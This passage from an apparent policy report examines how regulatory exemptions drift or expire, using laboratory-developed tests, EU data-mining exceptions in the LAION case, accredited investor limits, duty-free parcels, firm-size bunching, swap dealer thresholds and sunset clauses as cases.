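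The two proposed exemptions limit how much money a project raises, not how large it becomes. Ethereum's founders raised about $18 million by selling ether in 2014, well under the proposed $75 million limit. At its peak, ether was worth more than $500 billion. A cap on sales limits what the first buyers can lose, which is a sensible aim for securities law, but does little about a token that becomes important later.

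### Whether early rules would have made crypto respectable

Some critics of crypto think governments were right to hold back, for reasons other than its size. After FTX failed, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz argued in the *Financial Times* that it was better to let crypto burn than to give it legitimacy by regulating it. For a related reason, a committee of British MPs wanted the government in 2023 to regulate consumer trading in coins like bitcoin as gambling. The committee said that treating it as a financial service would create a "halo" and make people think it safer than it is.

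The FSB's 2022 assessment gives this argument some support. It found that mainstream asset managers had mostly stayed out of crypto, partly because they lacked compliant products and custody services. When the first US fund based on regulated bitcoin futures opened in October 2021, investors put in more than $1 billion in two days. If pension funds and banks had invested earlier, the losses of 2022 might have spread much further. The industry itself wants rules. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, lobbied for the Clarity Act, and its vice chair told NPR that people should want crypto regulated "whether you love crypto or you hate crypto".

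But staying unregulated did not keep the public out, and Japan is good evidence that early rules can protect people. Because of the law that followed Mt. Gox, FTX's Japanese subsidiary had kept its customers' assets separate, and it began returning them in February 2023. Customers of the main exchange waited two more years for their first payments. Japan's rules did not prevent every loss. In January 2018 hackers stole about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, an exchange operating while its application to register was pending. Crypto trading in Japan also boomed in 2017, the year registration began, which fits the halo argument, though it boomed in many other places that year.

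The worry about legitimacy applies most to rules that invite banks and pension funds in, and much less to a requirement that exchanges keep customers' money separate from their own. The benefit per customer is large even when the industry is tiny, so on Bradford's calculation only very small firms should be exempt. The requirement also need not imply approval. Firms that use the Swiss cap, for example, have to tell their customers that nobody is supervising them.

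## Research exemptions that became commercial: laboratory tests and training data

An exemption can also depend on who does something and why. Two such exemptions began with the work of hospitals, universities and non-profit groups, and companies later built large businesses on that work. In American medicine, the regulator left alone the tests that laboratories designed for their own use. In European copyright law, research bodies may copy protected works to analyse them, and a German non-profit relied on that rule when it built a dataset that companies used to train image generators.

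### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

Medical laboratories get many of their tests as kits from manufacturers, but they can also design and run their own, called laboratory-developed tests. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over medical devices. The agency enforced its device rules on kits but generally not on laboratories' own tests. A laboratory could use most of the tests it designed without registering with the FDA, showing the agency evidence that they worked, or reporting errors that harmed patients.

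FDA explained the reasons for this in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule with which it tried to end the policy. In 1976 laboratories mostly made these tests in small volumes for their local communities, often to diagnose rare diseases. Specialists carried them out by hand, and doctors in the institution treating the patient interpreted the results.

The FDA claims that its staff assumed laboratory-developed tests would be small in scale, but it made this claim almost fifty years later, while arguing that times had changed. It concedes that the policy "developed as a matter of practice", and it had never made small scale a condition of the policy. The FDA usually defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single certified laboratory designs, makes and uses, with no limit on the number of patients.

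One laboratory can serve a whole country if couriers bring it the samples. Large companies now market their own tests nationally and run them in very high volumes. Many of these tests guide serious decisions, such as which cancer drug a patient should get, and some use components that manufacturers sell for research only. The industry came to treat the exemption as a second route to market, describing tests as "launched as LDTs" (laboratory-developed tests). According to *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, FDA's economic analysis of its 2024 rule, some firms claimed a link with a laboratory to get the exemption. Contract manufacturers, for example, called themselves consultants and designed tests for laboratories to run.

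### How many tests there are

The FDA did not enforce registration either, so nobody knows how many of these tests exist. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) found no database that covers them all. The FDA once estimated that 650 laboratories made such tests (The Pew Charitable Trusts, *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?*, 2019). In 2016 an IT firm put the number of genetic tests alone at 60,000 (G2 Intelligence, *FDA LDT Regulation Could Affect 60,000+ Tests*, 2016).

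For its 2024 rule, the FDA used New York data to estimate how many tests laboratories nationwide had developed themselves. About 50 of the roughly 500 New York laboratories certified for complex testing offered at least one such test, with an average of 67 each. Applying the same 10% share to the country's 11,808 certified laboratories gives 1,181 laboratories and about 79,000 tests, with around 10,000 new or substantially changed tests each year. The FDA's range for the total was 40,000 to 158,000. The central figure could well be too low, because New York is the only state known to require approval for these tests, which may discourage laboratories there from making them.

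But most tests that doctors order are still FDA-authorised. Such tests made up 93.9% of those ordered in 2021 in a study by the University of Utah and ARUP Laboratories, a large laboratory that opposed the rule, Medical Device Network reported. Both findings can be true, because laboratories offer thousands of specialised tests that doctors rarely order. The share of orders is also a poor measure of risk, since a routine cholesterol check counts the same as a test used to choose a cancer treatment.

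### What went wrong with some of them

Some of the best evidence on quality comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA's leniency does not extend to tests for declared emergencies, so it reviewed many laboratory tests that it would not normally have seen. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2023) reports that 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories for tests that detect the virus's genetic material had problems with the test's design or with the evidence that it worked. One academic medical centre had checked its test on only 12 positive samples and detected all of them. The FDA asked for more, and after another 12 the test had detected 71% of the 24, so it missed about seven of the new ones.

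These laboratories were working in a hurry, and a test with weak evidence behind it may still be accurate. But the technique was well understood, so newer kinds of test would probably do worse. In a separate study, researchers sent identical samples to 19 laboratories, and only seven reported every result correctly (eight on a later reanalysis). In 2016 the FDA learned of a healthy person who had received an implanted defibrillator because a genetic test wrongly found a heart disorder. The device then gave the patient potentially fatal shocks. Some laboratories asked the FDA to approve a test, failed to meet its standards and sold the test anyway. One such test supposedly predicted heart disease from a gene that, according to the agency, had no association with it.

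Other figures sound worse than they are. The proposal cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that positive results from certain prenatal screening tests were wrong about 85% of the time. Suppose a condition affects one pregnancy in 10,000, and a test detects every case and gives a false alarm in 0.06% of the others. Among 10,000 pregnancies there will be one true positive and about six false ones, so 86% of the positives are wrong even though the test is very accurate. The danger is that patients and doctors will treat a screening result as a diagnosis, and the investigation found that some did so because of the companies' marketing.

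### The laboratories' side

Under a 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a federal health agency certifies laboratories and inspects their operations and the qualifications of their staff. The agency does not check a test before patients get it, or assess whether the result indicates the disease. New York does review tests in advance, and its health department told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved as submitted.

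Speed is a stronger argument for the exemption. A laboratory that designs its own test can change it when a new mutation appears, without waiting for a manufacturer or a regulator. In February 2020 American public health laboratories received a faulty government test kit for COVID-19. The emergency rule that exposed weak tests also kept other laboratories from using their own tests, including good ones, until the FDA had authorised them. The agency relaxed the rule at the end of the month, but the country had lost weeks of testing.

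The strongest argument for the exemption is that it protects patients with rare diseases. ARUP Laboratories told the FDA that its proposal would reduce, and often end, access to essential tests, particularly for these patients. Bradford's calculation from the start of this report shows why the argument is strong. Suppose that reviewing a test costs the equivalent of $40,000 a year and prevents $20 of harm per patient. Review is then worthwhile above 2,000 patients a year. For a test that 50 people need each year, review would cost $800 per patient, and the laboratory would probably drop the test. For a test with 200,000 patients a year, review would cost 20 cents per patient. This is a good case for exempting rare tests, but not the tests that big companies sell nationally. The number of patients per test would have been a sensible threshold, but the FDA never had the counts to apply it.

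### Attempts to end the policy

The FDA began with partial measures. In 1997 it restricted the sale of the main ingredients of laboratories' tests, and in 2006 it drafted guidance for tests that use an algorithm to turn several measurements into a score. In 2014 it published drafts of a general policy, but it dropped them in January 2017 to give Congress time to legislate. In August 2020 the health department, which includes the FDA, announced that the agency would not review laboratory tests in advance without first making a formal rule. The department withdrew that statement 15 months later. Akin Gump's *FDA’s Proposed Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests* (2023) recounts that Congress then failed to pass a law on the subject in 2022, although the FDA supported it.

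The FDA proposed its own rule in October 2023 and made it final in May 2024, after more than 6,500 comments. The rule would have phased in the duties over four years, starting with error reporting and ending with advance review. New exemptions let laboratories keep existing tests without advance review, and let a hospital system make a test for its own patients if no authorised test met their needs. The agency also continued to exempt what it called "1976-Type LDTs", which use manual techniques and clinically approved components within one laboratory. It thus put in writing some of the conditions that it thought the original policy had assumed.

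The FDA estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs, but the estimates were shaky. In the proposal, it put the benefits at $31.4 billion a year and the costs at $5.9 billion. Seven months later, its central estimates were $3.5 billion and $1.3 billion. The new exemptions explain part of the drop, but the agency had also cut its estimate of the benefit from fewer cancer deaths to about a fiftieth of the original figure. Laboratories did not have to report these harms, so the agency could hardly have estimated them well.

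### The 2025 decision

An association of laboratories and an association of molecular diagnosticians sued, and on March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, set aside the entire rule. Jordan (2025) held that the device law had never covered these tests, because a device is a manufactured article that somebody sells, whereas a laboratory's test is "a proprietary methodology performed by only the developing laboratory", as quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Federal judge blocks FDA's regulation of lab-developed tests*. Congress had dealt with laboratories separately in 1988, and according to Axios (2025), Jordan thought the FDA was trying to "circumvent that legislative decision". The FDA had argued that the device law defines a device by its use, whoever makes it, and that the 1988 law supplements the device law rather than replacing it.

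If Jordan was right, there had never been an exemption, because the FDA had no authority over laboratory tests in the first place. Nobody needed to settle that question while the agency was not enforcing its rules. The delay probably hurt the FDA. In June 2024, seven weeks after the agency issued its rule, the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An earlier rule would have been judged under a legal standard more favorable to the FDA, and would have faced a smaller industry.

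The FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from a blood-banking association that had opposed the rule. In September 2025 the agency restored the old wording of its regulation. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that losing the rule costs patients $3.7 billion a year in benefits and saves $1.4 billion in costs. It adds that the ranges around these estimates overlap, so the country may be better off without the rule, and that the figures leave out any effect on innovation. One trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but an Act of Congress is now the surest way to regulate these tests.

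### Europe's two exceptions for data mining

Copyright law restricts copying, and a computer has to copy a text or picture before it can analyse it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive therefore allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. It has two exceptions for this, one for researchers and one for everybody.

Article 3 allows research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums, to copy anything they can lawfully access, for scientific research, and to keep the copies to check their results. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids the copying has no effect. To qualify, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify for a project if a company with decisive influence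 over the organisation gets preferential access to the results.

Article 4 covers anyone, for any purpose, including profit. But rights holders can reserve their rights, and for online works they must do so in a machine-readable form. Once they have reserved them, a company needs their permission.

Lawmakers reasoned in the directive's preamble that Article 3 would do rights holders minimal harm because it covers only bodies that carry out scientific research, and that governments should therefore not compensate them. This was an assumption, because the article sets no limit on how much a researcher may copy. Lawmakers did foresee commercial mining and wrote Article 4 for it.

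### LAION

LAION is a non-profit association in Germany that publishes free data for AI research. In 2022 it released a dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, according to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The dataset is a table of links to pictures on the web, with a description and other details for each, and does not contain the pictures themselves. To make it, LAION downloaded each picture and used software to check whether the description matched.

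Stability AI, which had supported LAION with money and computing power, trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the dataset. LAION had advised against using the dataset for finished industrial products.

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found that LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. He sued to stop it from copying the picture. The Hamburg regional court dismissed his claim on September 27, 2024. It held that the German version of Article 3 permitted the copying because it was done for scientific research, and did not decide whether the German version of Article 4 also did. In passing, the court suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might count as a machine-readable reservation, since software can now understand one.

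The higher court rejected Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025, and gave LAION a broader victory. One reason, according to the court's statement, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), was that the general exception applied. The agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own, but it was not machine-readable at the time of the download. heise online's *AI Training* reports that a reservation in plain language was not sufficient.

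Second, the research exception applied. The judges held that compiling the dataset was already applied research, because it was methodical, verifiable, and aimed at later knowledge. It did not matter that companies could also use the dataset, because no private company had a determining influence on LAION. The court allowed a further appeal, and the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

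The ruling fits the text of the exception, but it shows that the test of company influence can do little in a case like this. Lawmakers wrote the test to catch a company that runs a research body from behind the scenes and takes the results for itself. A dataset that anyone can download gives nobody preferential access. LAION followed good research practice by publishing its work, which also made that work available to every AI company.

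LAION's exception did not cover the companies, however. The dataset contains only links, so a company that trains a model on it has to download the pictures again and needs its own legal basis for doing so. In Europe that is normally Article 4, which lets photographers opt out. The company does save the labour of finding billions of pictures and matching them with descriptions.

It is also uncertain how far Article 4 protects the companies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the general exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training. An appeal is pending. If higher courts agree with Munich, compiling a dataset may be lawful in Germany while training a commercial model on it is not, at least where the model memorises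 its training data.

### Madey v. Duke

American patent law treated universities much more strictly. John Madey, a physicist, ran a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of its equipment. He left after falling out with the university, and sued when Duke kept using the equipment. Duke relied on an old judge-made defence for experimental use.

In 2002 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that the defence covers only work done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research is part of a university's business because it educates students, attracts grants and raises the university's standing. Duke's non-profit status and a project's lack of commercial use made no difference.

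The Hamburg judges asked whether LAION's copying was research and whether a company controlled it, while the American judges asked whether the work served the institution's own business. The American test excludes almost all commercial activity, but it also excludes almost all professional research, because every professional researcher works for some institution.

### Purpose drift

These exemptions share a weakness that can be called purpose drift. Officials or judges decide whether an activity qualifies based on its purpose when it starts, and nobody has to decide again when the use changes. This can happen without anybody lying about the original purpose. The hospital laboratories of 1976 did serve local patients, and the Hamburg courts found that LAION was doing research.

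Drift happened differently in each case. With medical tests, the exempt activity itself grew and became commercial while still fitting the definition. There was no particular day on which a laboratory stopped being the kind the FDA had in mind. With training data, LAION remained a non-profit, and other organisations used its work commercially. Monitoring only the exempt body will miss this. CFTC staff faced a mixture of the two with PredictIt, a university project that a company helped run.

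The simplest remedy for the first kind is to tie the exemption to a measurable quantity, such as the number of patients per test, and to require even exempt laboratories to report it. Reporting costs little compared with advance review, and it would have shown the FDA decades earlier how far the activity had spread and given it better evidence to show Congress.

For the second kind, the EU's approach of asking the legal question again for each new copier is sound, because the original researcher does not have to predict or police what others will do. But the approach relies on photographers and their agencies to write machine-readable reservations, and Kneschke's agency had not written one.

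It may also fail when a research body trains a model itself and publishes it. A company that downloads the model doesn't need to copy any pictures, so there may be no later copying for an opt-out to apply to, unless the model has memorised some of them. Whether Article 3 covers the training of such a model is unsettled, and the research exemption in the EU's AI Act raises a similar question about models released outside the laboratory.

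## Size thresholds: how they drift, and how automatic triggers work

A numerical limit, such as one on patients per test, can also stop working as intended. Inflation can change what it covers, lawmakers can raise it for new reasons, and firms can arrange to stay exempt. Some laws try to limit an exemption with an automatic trigger, which changes a firm's duties on a set date or at a set size without a new vote.

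### Drift: the accredited investor

A company that sells shares to the American public normally has to register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information about itself. One popular exemption lets it instead raise any amount privately from "accredited investors", people whose money or training supposedly shows that they can judge the risk or survive a loss. In 1982 the SEC required individuals to have a net worth above $1 million or an annual income above $200,000. It later added a joint income threshold of $300,000 for couples, stopped counting a person's home towards net worth, and admitted holders of certain professional licences. It has never raised the dollar amounts to match inflation.

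The share of households that met the limits for accredited investors rose from 1.8% (1.51 million) in 1983 to 18.5% (24.3 million) in 2022, according to an SEC staff review reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023). The staff attributed the rise largely to inflation. The $1 million wealth limit from 1982 would have been about $3.04 million by 2022 if it had kept pace with inflation, so the wealth test is now roughly a third as demanding. The SEC estimates that 31% of households will qualify in 2032 if the limits do not change, as the law firm Dorsey notes in *SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* (2023).

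Household figures overstate the number of people who qualify as accredited investors, because four people who share a home and earn $75,000 each can look like one investor earning $300,000. *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed individuals for the SEC, found that 12.6% qualified. Inflation has greatly enlarged the group that companies may sell to, but only 4.3% of the people who qualified owned any private securities, against 1.1% of everyone else.

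In August 2020 the SEC considered tying the accredited investor limits to inflation and decided against it. The majority argued that indexing would reduce the supply of capital for private companies, and that investors have access to far more information than they did in 1982. Commissioners Crenshaw and Lee dissented. In *SEC Commissioners Crenshaw and Lee Discuss Failure to Modernize Accredited Investor Definition* (2020), they replied that private companies do not have to publish the information, so better technology does not help investors find it. They worried most about older people, who may have reached $1 million through slow saving rather than skill at investing. They also listed what the SEC did not know about this market, including how many people took part and how they fared.

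Nobody in 1982 decided to admit nearly a fifth of American households, and because rising prices caused the change, nobody had to defend it. The majority may still have been right that a larger pool is a good thing. The SEC may now widen the definition deliberately. Its July 2026 agenda includes possible knowledge exams, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). An exam would at least not get easier as prices rise.

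The SEC has a similar limit that has kept up with inflation. A registered investment adviser may charge a share of the profits only to "qualified clients", and in 2010 Congress required the SEC to adjust the dollar limits for inflation every five years. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, lists adjustments in 2011, 2016 and 2021, and a further one that took effect on June 29, 2026 and raised the net worth limit from $2.2 million to $2.7 million. An investor with $1.2 million can therefore buy unregistered shares in a start-up but cannot agree to a performance fee with a registered adviser. This gap exists because Congress required regular adjustments to one limit and left the other to the SEC, rather than because of any theory of investor protection.

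Inflation can widen or narrow an exemption. The accredited investor limits are minimums, so rising prices let more people use that exemption. Where a law exempts firms below a dollar amount, rising prices push small firms out. Since 1998, SEC rules have counted an investment fund as "small" only if it has less than $50 million in assets, and the agency has proposed raising that limit to $10 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Proposes Increasing Small Entity Asset Thresholds for Advisers and Funds*. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so adjusting for inflation alone would raise the limit to about $100 million. The rest of the increase reflects the industry's growth, so indexing to the market instead of prices can make a threshold a hundred times higher. Technology can also change who is covered, as when cheaper computation brings more AI developers over a training-compute threshold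 each year.

### Loosening: the duty-free parcel

American customs officials used to let small items in free when collecting the duty would cost more than the duty was worth. Congress authorised the practice in 1938 for goods worth up to $1 per person per day. The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025) quotes a Treasury official who said the aim was to avoid "spending a dollar to collect 50 cents". The cost of collection is Bradford's fixed cost in its simplest form. In 1948 the consultants McKinsey estimated that handling a dutiable parcel cost the government $1.59. A 20% duty would have covered that cost only on goods worth more than about $8, and McKinsey recommended a limit of $10.

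Congress refused to raise the limit in the early 1950s because witnesses feared that foreign mail-order firms would ship duty-free goods straight to American customers. In 1978 it raised the limit to $5, which almost exactly matched inflation since 1938. In 1993 it raised the limit to $200, although inflation would have justified only about $10. The Treasury had been allowed to exempt goods worth up to $5, but now had to exempt goods worth up to at least $200. In 2016 the limit rose to $800, this time with the stated purpose of making trade cheaper for businesses and consumers.

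| Fiscal year | Duty-free parcels (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 120 |
| 2015 | 139 |
| 2020 | 637 |
| 2021 | 772 |
| 2022 | 685 |
| 2023 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 1,360 |

These are the customs agency's counts, as reported by the agency and the Congressional Research Service, which gives 153 million for 2015. The timing suggests that the $800 limit caused the surge, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) lists it as one cause, along with online shopping and a simpler electronic entry process that the agency introduced in 2019.

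The higher limit probably mattered less than it seems. The average parcel in fiscal 2023 was worth $54, so at most 27% of parcels could have been worth over $200, since 27% of $200 is $54. At least 73% would therefore have entered free under the old $200 limit as well. Serletis warns in *U.S. Section 321 Imports Surge* that sellers' declared values are unreliable, but even a sizeable error would leave most parcels below $200. Almost none of this trade would have qualified under the $5 limit of 1978, so the decisive increase was probably the one in 1993, years before online shopping took off.

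The exemption also became more valuable from 2018, when the United States put extra tariffs on many Chinese goods, because parcels that qualified escaped them. Ordinary duties on clothing were already high, averaging about 18% on knitted garments in 2023. A retailer importing 10,000 knitted dresses worth $20 each in one container would owe roughly $36,000 in ordinary duty. If it mailed the same dresses from abroad to 10,000 customers, it would owe nothing, because the limit applied to each recipient each day and not to the trade as a whole. Shein and Temu built large businesses on direct shipment.

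Customs law lets officials make exceptions to the exemption to protect revenue or prevent unlawful imports. In 1951 a Treasury lawyer assured Congress that if mail-order firms drained the revenue, it would be the Treasury secretary's "duty to act". But the law set no date or import volume at which officials had to act. The Biden administration proposed only partial limits, in its last days in office.

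The Trump administration then ended the exemption for goods from China in May 2025 and from all other countries on August 29. *CBP has processed nearly 24 million parcels that would have been duty-free* (Baertlein, 2025) reports that postal traffic to the United States was down 81% that day. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law the administration had relied on does not authorise tariffs, but it did not address the parcels, and the president renewed the suspension the same day. In June the customs agency suspended the exemption indefinitely under its own powers, and in August a trade court upheld the president's move, as CP24's *U.S. court rules Trump can end tariff exemption for small parcels* (2026) reports. Congress has also passed a law that ends the exemption on July 1, 2027. Gifts worth up to $100 still enter duty-free.

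By mid-December 2025 the government had collected more than $1 billion on 246 million low-value shipments, or about $4 each, according to Supply Chain Dive. The customs agency argues that electronic filing has made collection so cheap that the original reason for the exemption is gone. That is plausible for the government, but the $4 doesn't include what sellers, postal services and customers spend on the paperwork, and small merchants can't spread those costs as easily as Shein can. The EU's charge is simpler. Since July 1, 2026, it has collected a flat €3 for each type of item in a parcel worth less than €150 (Ang, 2026, *New EU duties on parcels from July 1*). Officials don't have to value the goods precisely, but €3 is 30% of the price of a €10 shirt and only 2% of the price of a €140 coat.

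### Bunching: staying at 49 employees

A French firm that hires its fiftieth employee becomes subject to extra labour rules. These have included setting up a works council and a safety committee, sharing profits with staff, and following a longer procedure for collective redundancies. Economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated the cost of these rules in a 2016 study, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

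Their method relies on the number of firms normally falling smoothly as size increases, close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. In France the line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above, and firms well above 50 are scarcer than the line for smaller firms predicts. The economists fitted these features to a model in which managers differ in ability and choose how many people to hire. They used the bulge to estimate how much business firms will give up to avoid the rules, and the shortage of larger firms to estimate how much the rules raise the cost of each worker.

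They found that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages cannot fall to absorb the cost, and 1.3% if they can. The bulge is solid evidence that firms respond to the threshold, though some may report fewer staff than they have. The GDP figures are less certain because they depend on the model, especially its assumption about wages. They also include the cost of the rules but not the value of a works council to the people it represents.

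Firms can also split up or sell. Project DisCo's *What Beer Can Teach Us About the Unintended Consequences*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, describes American craft brewers that lose favourable distribution terms above a certain size. Some slow their growth and others sell to a large brewer, although the rule was meant to help small ones. The evidence is anecdotal and the association has an interest in the argument, but the incentive is real. Splitting is easier to forbid than to detect. In 1953 Congress barred importers from dividing one order into several parcels to stay below the duty-free limit, although a Treasury lawyer had testified that customs could not enforce a limit on how often a person used the exemption by mail.

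Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines whether bunching is bad for society as well as for the firms. Unlike Bradford's calculation, his model allows firms to change how much they produce. The most efficient firms grow past the threshold and comply with the rule. Firms of middling efficiency cluster at the threshold, and the rest produce less than the threshold anyway.

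Suppose a unit of output causes $5 of harm if the firm is exempt from a rule and $2 if it complies. A firm that makes 100 units and complies causes $200 of harm. If the exemption covers firms that make up to 49 units and the firm shrinks to fit, the harm rises to $245. If the exemption stops at 30 units, a firm that shrinks to fit causes only $150. Society loses the goods the firm stops making but saves the cost of compliance. Kaplow finds that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong, and that a higher cost of compliance does not always justify a higher exemption. His result depends on the goods still doing harm when firms comply, as most regulated products do.

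Kaplow also collects studies of how exempt firms behave. In the United States, production shifted towards new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, which contributed to worse air quality. Some companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting, and the quality of their reports fell relative to companies slightly above the threshold. Small firms are also less likely to be able to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit is weaker for the same firms that regulation exempts.

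Richard Pierce's objection that small firms cause more than their share of harm is therefore stronger than Bradford allowed. An exemption can draw harmful work towards the firms it covers, so a regulator who measures the harm those firms cause before granting the exemption will underestimate the harm they cause afterwards.

### A trigger that its authors postponed

In a swap, two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required firms that deal in swaps to register with the CFTC and follow rules such as capital and reporting requirements, and it told regulators to exempt firms that do little dealing. The CFTC measures a firm's dealing over the previous 12 months by notional amount, the sum used to calculate the payments. If two firms swap interest rates on a $100 million loan, the whole $100 million counts,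 even if only $1 million changes hands in a year. Eighty such swaps would count as $8 billion of dealing.

The CFTC set the threshold at $3 billion but started with $8 billion for a phase-in period, which was to end on December 31, 2017. The lower threshold would then apply to every firm automatically. The CFTC postponed that date twice, by a year each time. CFTC's *Order Establishing a New De Minimis Threshold Phase-In Termination Date* says the threshold would drop "absent further action by the Commission", and the order was that further action. In November 2018, about a year before the final deadline, the commissioners voted unanimously to keep the threshold at $8 billion permanently. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the chairman, said this would give the market "certainty that the threshold will not fall from $8 billion to $3 billion" (Giancarlo (2018), in *Statement of Chairman J. Christopher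 Giancarlo Regarding the Final Rule*).

The decision was defensible. The CFTC had used the extra years to study trading data, and found that the rules already covered about 98% of swap transactions at the $8 billion threshold, according to Mondaq's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer*. A $3 billion threshold would have brought in many more firms while covering little additional trading. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception* (2018), Berkovitz gave this analysis as his reason for supporting the change. Still, the trigger never changed any firm's duties. It only set a deadline for the CFTC to decide, which the CFTC could move.

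### A trigger that took effect

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 eased the rules for "emerging growth companies", newly listed firms with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. They can go public with two years of audited accounts instead of three, disclose less about executive pay, and do without an outside auditor's report on their financial controls. Congress required the SEC to adjust the revenue limit for inflation every five years, and the limit has been $1.235 billion since 2022.

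The status ends at the first financial year-end after the fifth anniversary of a company's first public share sale. It ends sooner if annual revenue reaches the limit, if outside investors hold enough of the company's shares by value (usually $700 million), or if the company issues more than $1 billion of debt in three years. A company that uses the calendar year as its financial year and first sold shares in June 2021 loses the status on December 31, 2026. If its revenue reached $1.3 billion in 2024, it lost the status at the end of that year instead.

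The status ends without anyone having to make a finding, and companies have been losing it on schedule. But in 2020 the SEC changed a separate rule so that most listed companies with less than $100 million in revenue no longer need the auditor's report at all. When those companies lose the status, one of the main duties they were supposed to take on no longer applies to them.

### Why some changes happened and others did not

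| Threshold | What has to happen for it to change | Who can prevent the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited investor | The SEC votes for new limits | The SEC, by doing nothing | Same dollar limits since 1982 |
| Qualified client | The SEC issues an inflation order every five years | Congress | Adjusted four times |
| Duty-free parcels | Officials make an exception or Congress acts | Officials, by doing nothing | Suspended in 2025, after nearly tenfold growth |
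| Swap dealers | A date arrives | The CFTC, by order | Postponed twice, then cancelled |
| Emerging growth companies | A date arrives or the company passes a limit | Congress | Takes effect company by company |

The scheduled changes took effect on time where only an Act of Congress could have stopped them. The swap-dealer rule and the JOBS Act both set a date, but the CFTC could move its date with a single vote. Firms dealing in $3 billion to $8 billion of swaps had good reason to ask for a delay, and nobody stood to lose as much from it as they stood to gain. Companies also wanted longer relief under the JOBS Act, and in 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let some low-revenue companies avoid the auditor's report for up to ten years, but the Senate did not pass it. The GENIUS Act falls between these two cases. A stablecoin issuer that passes $10 billion moves to the federal framework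 automatically unless a regulator waives the move.

How easily officials can measure a firm's size only partly explains whether an automatic trigger takes effect. Revenue is a better measure than swap volume, because auditors check it and anyone can read it, while a swap dealer adds up its own trades. But the CFTC postponed its trigger for reasons other than a lack of data, and the case for cancelling the scheduled drop in its threshold grew stronger as its data improved. Measurement matters more when the size of a service is open to dispute, as with the EU's 45-million-user tier, where the Commission also has to designate each platform before the duties begin.

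A trigger that an agency can't stop is also a problem when the limit is wrong. If Congress had written the $3 billion figure into the statute, the CFTC would have had to register firms that its own analysis suggested were not worth registering. The five-year adjustments for qualified clients avoid this problem because they change a number by a formula that is hard to get badly wrong. The JOBS Act avoids much of it by giving each company its own date, so a mistake in the limit affects a few companies at a time rather than a whole market on one day.

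Neither kind of trigger would have caught the parcel trade, because both measure one firm at a time. A trigger based on total parcels could have. Parcel numbers rose 88% between 2018 and 2021, which implies about 410 million in 2018, so a clause ending the exemption above 300 million parcels a year would have taken effect by then. However, every small exporter would have lost the exemption because a few giant ones had grown. A limit per seller would have been fairer, but the customs agency often did not know who the seller was. It began testing ways to collect that information in 2019, when hundreds of millions of parcels were already arriving each year.

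## Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews: how they have performed

A sunset clause ends a law or an exemption for everyone on a fixed date unless lawmakers vote to renew it, so it doesn't depend on measuring a firm, as most of the triggers described so far do. A review clause only obliges officials to evaluate the law by a set date, and the law stays in force whatever they find.

### What happens if nobody votes

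In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It did not renew the ban, so from September 2004 people could buy the guns again. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for individuals until the end of 2025. Letting the cuts expire would have raised most people's taxes, and in July 2025 Congress made most of the cuts permanent.

Both provisions had sunset clauses, but legislative inaction helped opposite sides. When a regulation expires, people are free to do what it restricted, so its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. When an exemption or tax cut expires, the ordinary rules apply again, so its beneficiaries have to win the vote. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) distinguishes temporary laws from permanent ones by their default rule of termination. If a legislature is too divided to pass anything, temporary regulations and temporary exemptions both expire.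 Most research on sunsets concerns regulations and the agencies that enforce them, so evidence that sunsets cut red tape is of little use for judging whether they end exemptions.

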